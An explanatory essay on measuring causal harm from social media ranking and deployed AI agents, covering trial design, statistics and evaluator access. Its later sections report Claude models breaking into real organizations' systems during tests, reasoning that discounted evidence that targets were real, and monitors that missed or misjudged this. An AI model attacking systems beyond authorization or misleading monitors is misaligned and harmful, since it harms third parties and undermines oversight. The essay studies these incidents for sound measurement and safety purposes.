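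Interference may also help explain why some feed trials found larger effects than others. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found in their ranked feeds and reshared. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the software moved hostile posts down no matter who had shared them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that this is partly why that trial found a larger effect than the trials with Meta. That trial also changed what people saw much more, which is at least as good an explanation.

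They go too far, though, in calling such problems "fundamental barriers" to meaningful causal inference. Felton's distinction shows why. If the participants in a trial don't affect one another, the trial gives an unbiased estimate of the local effect, even though non-participants affect all of them. That estimate is useful to someone deciding whether to quit, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the global effect.

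Natural experiments compare whole towns or counties, so they capture more of the interference, including the effects neighbours have on one another. They still miss effects that spread nationally. If Twitter made cable news coverage angrier, viewers in counties with few Twitter users would become angrier too, and comparing counties would understate Twitter's effect.

### Persistence after removal

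Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "hysteresis" for an effect that persists after its cause is removed. For example, people who have spent years learning a language with the app Duolingo would remain about as fluent if researchers made them stop for a week, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

A person's outcome depends on their whole history of use. The effect of exposure is the difference between someone who has used a platform for years and the same person if they had never joined. A deactivation trial compares two people with the same long history, one of whom stops for a few weeks. Suppose ranking has made a user 0.3 s.d. more hostile over the years, and this effect halves with each year away from the platform. After five weeks away, it would have faded by 6%, or about 0.02 s.d., which is too small a change for the 2020 deactivation trial to have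 detected reliably.

In the trial on X, opinions moved when researchers switched ranking on but not when they switched it off. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see this asymmetry as a very good illustration of hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. They conclude that ranking very likely has asymmetrical effects on both opinions and polarization, but the trial supports this only for opinions. Switching ranking on or off did not change affective polarization, so persistence cannot explain that null result, at least over seven weeks.

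The persistence of Facebook's influence also can't explain why the deactivation trials and the German outages disagree, because an outage takes people off Facebook too. If Facebook's influence easily outlasts five weeks away, an outage of a day or so should hardly affect attacks, yet attacks appeared to fall. The outage estimates are imprecise, but if they are right, Facebook contributed to attacks through something that acts quickly, which surveys of attitudes would probably not detect.

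### Feedback over time

In a feedback loop, a change in one thing alters a second, which then changes the first again. For example, a user clicks on an angry video, YouTube recommends more of them, and the user acquires a taste for them. Suppose the first change has size d and each round of reactions adds r times the previous one. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

total effect = d ÷ (1 − r)

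With r = 0.8, the total effect is 5d, but the effect after three rounds is d × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 2.44d. A trial that ended then would measure about half of the long-run effect.

A loop can also shrink an effect. With r = −0.5, each round partly cancels the one before, and the total is two-thirds of d, so a short trial would overstate the long-run effect. People behaved this way in the Indian experiment with random posts, where those who saw fewer toxic posts shared a larger proportion of them. Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial.

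The feedback loops that matter most for politics probably involve the people who write posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite researchers who found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil tweets received. Changing the feeds of a few thousand users gives politicians no reason to write differently, and Munger objects that even the huge 2020 project with Meta could not vary the platforms' history or their effects on content creators.

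This is a good reason to think that trials understate the total effect of ranking, but it does not explain why natural experiments find larger effects. A senator's tweets reach every county, so a comparison between counties also misses most of this loop.

### Collective outcomes

Some outcomes, such as riots, depend on a group as a whole and can't be calculated by adding up separate effects on its members. Suppose a town has 25 people willing to join a riot, and a riot starts only if 30 turn up. If a feed makes five more people willing, the riot happens. In a town that started with ten willing people, five more would still be too few. Changing one person's feed in each town would almost never start or stop a riot, so a trial that did this would find no effect on riots in either town.

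The example matches part of the evidence. In Russia and the United States, social media increased hate crime only where a nationalist electorate or an organized hate group already existed, as we would expect if there were a threshold. But the increase in the United States came from crimes with a single perpetrator, which do not require a crowd.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also count polarization as a collective outcome, because it concerns relations between groups. That is less convincing for polarization as surveys measure it, because the national figure is an average of individual answers. The measure itself has no threshold, although interference and feedback can still make a trial's estimate too small.

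Trials on individuals can also overstate a collective effect. Trials found that fact-checks written by users, called "community notes", substantially reduced the sharing of misleading posts. But a model of how posts spread predicted little change in what people would see, because influential accounts reach most of their audience before a note appears. Later observational research confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much.

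### Weak instruments and selective publication

The opposing explanation is that natural experiments overestimate effects. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, reanalyzed 70 uses of instrumental variables from 67 articles in three leading journals. Researchers usually use an instrument because they suspect that the ordinary correlation is too large, so the instrumental variable estimate should tend to be smaller. In 68 of the 70 cases it was larger, and in 24 it was at least five times as large.

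The gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, but only when the instrument came from a natural event rather than an experiment. Lal and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the instruments affected the outcome other than through the treatment, and that dividing by the instrument's weak effect on the treatment magnified the error. When they recalculated the uncertainty with more reliable methods, between 17% and 35% of the results were statistically insignificant, compared with 10% in the original articles.

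The review covers political science broadly, so it cannot show which social media studies are wrong. The Russian hate crime estimate is the most at risk of being wrong, because its instrument has an F-statistic of 6.4, below even the older, more lenient threshold of 10. The estimate based on Trump's golf outings is also suspect because it is 18 times the ordinary correlation. The Twitter festival instrument is strong, and the main German analysis does not use an instrument.

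Selective publication can exaggerate results even when the method is sound. Suppose a platform increases attacks by 5%, and each natural experiment has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An estimated increase is statistically significant only if it is at least 9.8%, so about one study in six would find a significant increase. If journals published only those studies, every published estimate would be about twice the true effect or more.

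Researchers can also try several analyses and report the one that reaches significance, a practice known as p-hacking. Natural experiments offer many choices, such as how long a fault must last to count as an outage or which towns to leave out. Five either-or choices allow 32 analyses. If these were independent and there was no effect, the chance that at least one reached significance would be 81%. The analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

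Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, looked for traces of both practices in more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. The problem was worst in studies that use instruments, and smaller but still noticeable in studies that compare changes over time between places, as the German one does. The most prestigious journals did no better than the others, and the problem did not lessen over time. When two other researchers later adjusted the data for rounding errors, the result for instruments held up, but the evidence of p-hacking around the 5% threshold became much weaker for studies that compare changes over time. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) concede this exception in a reply, also called *Methods Matter*.

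These averages do not show that any particular study is flawed. The German and American researchers ran placebo tests that could have undermined their findings, and a journal published the Myanmar study even though it found no general increase in conflict. But Müller and Schwarz co-wrote the German study and both of the American ones, so the three provide less independent confirmation than studies by three separate teams would.

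The large trials limited p-hacking by registering their analyses in advance, but correcting for many registered outcomes reduces false positives at the risk of missing real effects. Munger, in *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, complains that the 2020 deactivation trial registered so many outcomes that, after correcting for their number, it could not confirm a change in votes large enough to matter in a close election. With the strictest common correction for 16 tests, a trial needs about 1.8 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting an effect as it would without correction. The 2020 trial used a milder correction, but the same trade-off applies.

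### What a precise null result rules out

The researchers who tested chronological feeds with Meta wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason, 2023). That fairly describes what happens to individuals who lose the ranked feed for three months while everyone around them keeps it. The findings are evidence against the claim that ranking quickly makes the average user much more hostile through their own feed.

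How well a trial's result predicts the effect on a whole society depends on the size of the interference. In the 2020 deactivation trial, the interval for affective polarization ran from a reduction of 0.06 s.d. to no change. If interference multiplied the effect as much as it did in the voting experiment, removing Facebook from everyone could reduce polarization by anywhere from nothing to 0.34 s.d. (0.06 × 5.7). The upper figure equals about 16 years of growth in US polarization. The complex-systems argument explains how trials could miss a large effect, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

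Gentzkow adds in *Academic Keynote Matthew Gentzkow* that affective polarization was already rising before social media existed. So social media cannot have started the rise, though it could have sped it up later. We can't use trials to work out how much of the past increase social media caused because, as Felton points out, measuring a cause's effects is different from explaining something that has already happened.

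Randomizing groups of connected people could close some of the gap. Platforms have long done this in their own product tests, but the studies with Meta randomized individuals. Outside researchers can't easily do it, because a browser extension changes only the feeds of people who install it, a limit that *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) acknowledges.

### Why individual trials cannot settle the question of violence

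Suppose one person in 100,000 commits a violent political act each year, and a ranked feed raises that rate by 10%, to 1.1 in 100,000. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of people they need in each group, each followed for a year, is approximately

n = 7.85 × 2 × rate ÷ (difference in rates)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% power. The rate appears because the variance of a rare yes-or-no event is almost equal to its rate, and the 2 is there because both groups vary. This gives

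n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.000001² = 157 million

The two groups in such a trial would together nearly equal the population of the United States. Each group would need about 170,000 times the person-years provided by the six-week group in the 2020 deactivation trial, which were about 920. Even if the feed doubled the rate of violence, each group would need about 2.4 million people for a year.

Randomizing whole towns to capture interference would require an even larger sample, because people in the same town share police forces, football matches and local quarrels, which makes their outcomes correlated. The required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.0001, it roughly doubles.

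Natural experiments don't have to recruit people, but they need just as many violent events. The imaginary trial would record about 1,570 attackers in one group and 1,727 in the other, or roughly 3,300 in total. The German study had 3,335 incidents, so even if it had compared two otherwise identical halves of the country, one exposed to Facebook and one not, it could only just have detected a 10% difference. The Indian study of hashtags had 99 attacks, enough to reliably detect an increase of about 80% in a similar comparison.

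Trials of attitudes are much cheaper, but a null result on attitudes does not rule out an effect on violence either. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and the most hostile person in every 100,000 commits an attack. Making everyone 0.02 s.d. more hostile would then increase attacks by about 10%. The trial that switched X's ranking on had one of the most precise results for affective polarization, but its interval, from −0.04 to 0.03 s.d., includes a change of that size. Violence surely depends on more than hostility, so the calculation shows only that a negligible change in average hostility is compatible with a noticeable change in violence.

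A feed that affects only a few people may barely change the average. If it made one user in 10,000 more hostile by 3 standard deviations and didn't affect the rest, average hostility would rise by 0.0003 standard deviations. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen users would include, on average, one such person, and a trial that relies on volunteers might well include none.

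## Measuring the harm done by deployed AI agents

Platforms could best have tested whether ranking causes violence before they turned it on for everyone, by leaving it off in some towns. Companies are now releasing AI agents that send emails, change files and spend money for their users. For many of these products, companies can still keep a comparison group without access.

### What carries over from ranking

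Researchers who study agents can vary much the same things as researchers who study social media:

| Treatment in studies of social media | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Access to any AI agent |
| Use of a platform | Use of one company's agent |
| Ranking versus no ranking | An agent that acts versus one that only makes suggestions |
| One ranking objective versus another | One set of training or instructions versus another |

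Again, evidence from one row doesn't reliably apply to another. If a firm makes more billing errors after it adopts an agent, the cause might be the agent's instructions, its freedom to send bills without asking, or the loss of the clerks who used to check them. Interference and persistence also matter here, since an agent can affect people who don't use it, and some of its effects may continue after it is removed.

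The biggest difference from social media is that agents leave logs of their actions. Nobody can look up what a hateful post did to its reader, but if an agent deletes a company's customer records, the log will normally contain the command and the time. An investigator can then trace the harm to that command without a control group, because the records would rarely have disappeared otherwise. Logs are less helpful for harms that build up over many conversations, such as loneliness or a change in political views.

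Monitoring can also miss things. A staff member at the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the AI developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

In other ways, agents are harder to study than feeds. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

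In one of these incidents, four separate runs of the same model attacked the same target. Ten thousand copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, unlike human clerks, whose mistakes vary.

Agents also change quickly. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, one of the models involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The results of a year-long trial may therefore apply to an agent the company has already replaced.

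The models broke into organizations that had no part in the tests. A survey of Claude's users would have found no harm, so researchers studying agents also have to look for harm among people who never used them.

### What a million clean tasks rule out

Suppose a company runs an agent on 1 million tasks and finds no serious harm. The true rate need not be zero. If each task independently has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1,000,000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is given by

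(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000,000

The true rate may therefore still be as high as about 3 per million. At that rate, the agent would cause about 3,000 serious harms if customers gave it a billion tasks. To lower the upper limit to one per billion, the company would need to observe 3 billion tasks with no serious harm.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when every copy of the agent behaves alike. Suppose the million tasks consist of 1,000 situations with 1,000 small variations each, and whether the agent does harm depends only on the situation. The company then has 1,000 independent observations instead of a million, and the limit becomes 3 per thousand, or 3 million harms in a billion tasks.

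Undetected harms also weaken the result. If the company's monitoring catches only half of serious harms, the original limit doubles to 6 per million.

An agent's causal effect is the difference between the harms that occur with it and those that would occur without it, so someone has to measure both. If an agent caused 3,000 harms in a billion tasks, and people doing the same tasks would have caused 5,000, the agent would have prevented 2,000.

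### Holdout groups

A company creates a holdout group by choosing some users at random and keeping the agent from them for a set time. It must do this before launch, because people who sign up early differ from people who don't. It must also decide in advance which harms to count and how to count them in both groups.

Agent logs alone aren't enough to compare harm between the two groups, because they don't record what people in the holdout group do without the agent. If a company uses the logs to count payments sent to the wrong person, it will find none in the holdout group, however many mistakes people there make by hand. Bank records or customer complaints would cover both groups.

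People in the holdout group may also use a competitor's agent. Suppose 60% of the people with access use the company's agent, 30% of the holdout group use a rival, and using either agent causes two extra costly mistakes a year per 100 users. The groups will then differ by only (0.6 − 0.3) × 2 = 0.6 mistakes a year per 100 people. This is a fair estimate of the harm added by the company's launch, but it understates the harm caused by using agents.

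A long-running holdout compares users who have no agent with users who have whichever version is current. A regulator may want that comparison, but it can't be used to tell which version caused the harm. The company could find that out by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks after each update.

Some trials of companion chatbots use a similar design, although chatbots mostly talk rather than act. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no significant effect on people's social lives. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 s.d. or more, which is several times larger than the effects in most of the social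 media trials.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which followed 981 people for four weeks but had no group without a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Randomly assigning the amount of use could help separate these explanations.

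### Rollouts by organization or region

Withholding an agent from some users and comparing them with the rest does not measure harm to other people. If some employers use an agent to screen job applications, for example, the applicants are at risk. Researchers would have to compare people who applied to employers that use the agent with people who applied to employers that don't.

A company can allow that comparison by randomizing the order in which organizations get the agent, with some starting in January, others in April and the rest in July. It would need to collect a few months of outcome data before the first group starts, and to stop its sales staff from moving keen customers up the list. Customers may accept this more readily than an experiment in which some organizations never get the agent.

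The price is a loss of precision. Suppose 200 organizations with 500 users each take part, and the correlation between outcomes within an organization is 0.02. Colleagues share managers, software and customers, and copies of the agent that work under the same set-up will tend to go wrong together. The correction used earlier for towns gives

effective number of users = 100,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.02) = 100,000 ÷ 10.98 ≈ 9,100

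The 100,000 users therefore carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. If 2% of users normally suffer a costly error each year, a trial with half the organizations in each group could reliably detect a rise to about 2.8%. With 100,000 independent users, it could detect a rise to about 2.25%.

Recruiting more users in the same organizations hardly helps. With 5,000 users in each, a million in total, the effective number would rise only to about 9,900, and it could never exceed 200 ÷ 0.02 = 10,000. Doubling the number of organizations to 400 instead would double the effective number from about 9,100 to about 18,200.

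Randomizing whole regions captures more of the harm to people outside the organizations, such as local competitors or job seekers. But a count of victims in each region would miss much of the effect on harms that travel over the internet, because an agent in Lyon can send a fraudulent email to someone in Lima. Researchers would instead have to count harms by where the agent was working, which requires logs or some other way to identify the agent responsible.

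### Trials of objectives and instructions

A company can also give every user the agent and randomly vary how it behaves. Some copies might ask for permission before deleting anything, while others follow the usual instructions. To compare the versions later, the company has to record which one handled each task.

This design could make a trial of rare harms possible. Political violence is too rare for a trial of individual users to measure, but an agent may complete millions of tasks in a week. Suppose the usual instructions lead to 3 serious harms per million tasks, and asking for permission halves that. By the formula used earlier for violence, each group would need

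7.85 × 2 × 0.000003 ÷ 0.0000015² ≈ 21 million tasks

An agent that does a billion tasks a year would complete both groups' tasks in about two weeks, possibly before the next version came out. If the tasks were so similar that each provided only a tenth as much information, the trial would take about five months. Either trial would detect only harm that shows up soon after the task, so it would miss harm that takes a year to emerge.

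Researchers have already varied the training and instructions of chatbots in trials of political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Among participants questioned again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

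*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how conversations with a chatbot affect attitudes to candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

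These are effects on people who agreed to have the conversation. If 1% of likely Trump voters had such a conversation outside the trial, a shift of 3.9 points in each would move the group's average by 0.04 points. To estimate a chatbot's effect on an election, researchers would also need to know how many people use it this way and how often it takes sides without being asked. They could get both figures from company logs.

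### Outages and bans

Researchers have used outages to study the effects of AI services, much as others used accidental outages on Facebook. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret it.

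Bans last longer but give people time to get around them. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers there with developers in other European countries. Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that evade blocks. A later version covering more users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced developers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

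These studies concern trading and programming, where records are public and events are frequent. Serious harms are much rarer. If an agent causes 3,000 of them a year and is down for ten hours in total, we would expect about three fewer, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

An agent's outages may not be random either. Services can fail because too many people are using them, and busy periods differ from quiet ones in other ways. An outage can also cause harm itself, for example by stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's files. And an outage of a few hours will not restore skills that someone has lost over years of letting an agent do their work.

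A company should record exactly when each outage began and ended and which customers it affected, so that the outage can be used to measure harm. It could also randomly choose when to take each group of customers offline for planned maintenance, which would turn routine downtime into a small randomized trial at almost no cost.

### Investigating incidents

When harm occurs, investigators can work backwards from it only if the company has kept the logs and an exact copy of the model, including its instructions and settings. Outsiders also need somewhere to report harm, and they may not know that an agent caused it unless agents identify themselves.

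A company's count of incidents depends on which transcripts it searches, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show. In July 2026, Anthropic first reported that it had found three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity.

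The results do not give a rate for ordinary use. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work. The incidents also occurred without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased, discounting evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have relied so much on Claude's stated beliefs. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have made a similar mistake, because it concluded from the model's reasoning in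 one incident that no real harm was occurring.

To test the new explanation, the company restarted models partway through an incident and edited the evidence they saw. This comes unusually close to observing a counterfactual, because investigators can run the same model from the same point many times and change one thing, which is impossible with a rioter and the feed he saw.

One model kept attacking as the evidence became clearer that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another became much less likely to attack when investigators added clues that it had no authorization. A third had stopped by itself during the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Investigators could not have learned this from a log of the incident alone.

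The reruns were experiments on the models' behaviour, so they can't show how often agents cause harm or how badly it affects the victims. In tests based on one incident, newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave on real systems.

### Data access under European law

Outside researchers need a company's data to run most of these designs. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a legal right to some of it. Qualifying researchers can ask the largest platforms and search engines directly for public data. Approved researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A company can ask for changes if a request would expose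 trade secrets or weaken its security.

Article 40 applies only to very large services, which at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, in *Digital Services Act*). The additional duties begin four months after a company learns of its designation, so researchers have had little time to use Article 40. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's work as an agent the designation covers. An agent that a bank runs for its own staff would probably fall outside the Act.

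The Commission has mainly enforced Article 40's rules on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making this data too hard for researchers to get. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

Enforcement can be much slower than the release of new agents. The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings against it over scam advertisements on December 3, 2026. Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the scam risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

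Those assessments and the outside audits that the Act requires are public, but they are long, legalistic and often hard to understand. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a search tool that Tech Policy Press built so that people could use an AI assistant to ask questions about these documents.

Researchers could use Article 40 for a causal study if the company had already run an experiment. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, mention the results of A/B tests (randomized product tests) among the data that researchers can request. Researchers could also ask for the dates of outages and staggered launches, and compare them with public records of harm. But they can't use the article to make a company create a holdout group. If the company launched an agent everywhere on the same day, there may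 be no comparison data to request.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so evaluators will examine that material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

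The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed what was missing.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

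According to White's letter, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. A comparison with an earlier period can't easily separate the effect of AI from the effects of new staff or more computing power. Anthropic could measure AI's effect more directly by randomly assigning some projects to go without AI help, though few researchers would volunteer to work on those projects.

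OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Organization | What it will study at OpenAI | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether monitors would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and information from staff needs its formal confirmation or independent proof |
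| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Works within agreed access and safety arrangements |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused.

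Critics think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that the evaluators could speak freely only with approved staff and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

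Even with better access, evaluators might not be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. The last point matters most for a study of outcomes, because the company could end a year-long trial before it produced results.

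These assessments examine models, monitoring and research inside the companies. None is a causal study of harm to the public. The work is valuable because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. But evaluators who stay inside the company will miss much of what happens after release, when customers give an agent passwords, money and badly written instructions.

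Evaluators with this kind of access could still help with such a study by checking that the company drew its holdout group at random, watching for changes to the agent during the trial and confirming that nobody removed customers with unfavorable results from the data. These checks would reduce the problem that arose in the dispute over Meta's partnership with academics. The company would have to agree in advance to let the evaluators publish the size of any effect, even if they had to leave out how the agent works.

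### Cost, privacy and consent

Companies already complain about the cost of supplying data. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called a request from Britain's online safety regulator the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. In a trial of an agent, the company would also lose sales, and customers in the holdout group might leave for a competitor.

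Planning the trial before launch keeps much of this cost down. Choosing customers at random is nearly free, and many companies already release products in stages. A company that withholds an agent from 1% of typical customers for a year loses at most about 1% of that year's revenue from the agent. Collecting outcomes costs more, particularly for people who never used the agent. A small developer could not afford that, so it makes sense to ask for trials only where an agent has many users or can do serious damage.

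Privacy is a harder problem because agents read emails, medical letters and company accounts. In a rollout by organization or region, researchers can often use totals, such as the number of fraud complaints per month, without seeing anyone's messages. If they need to link individuals to hospital or police records, a national statistics office could do the matching and release only the results. But people investigating an incident need the raw logs, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief could steal. Deleting logs after a fixed period, except those linked to a reported harm, would limit this risk but would also destroy evidence about harms that emerge late.

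The ethical objection to a randomized trial is that it may withhold a helpful agent from some people or expose others to a harmful one. Before launch, however, nobody may know whether the agent will help or harm people. Releasing it to everyone would expose more people to any harm and leave no one to compare them with. When a company can't serve everyone at once anyway, choosing customers by lottery is at least as fair as starting with those who pay most. A trial should also have a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

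That reply does not justify assigning people to an agent that researchers have good reason to think is more dangerous than the usual one. They can instead add a safeguard for randomly chosen users and compare them with users of the usual agent to measure how much harm the safeguard prevents.

People who are not users cannot easily consent to a trial, and they may object strongly when they find out. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich revealed that they had used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit debate forum without telling its members. The moderators filed a complaint, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. A company cannot ask everyone its agents might contact, but it could announce a trial publicly, have an independent ethics board review it, and make its agents identify themselves as AI when they contact someone.
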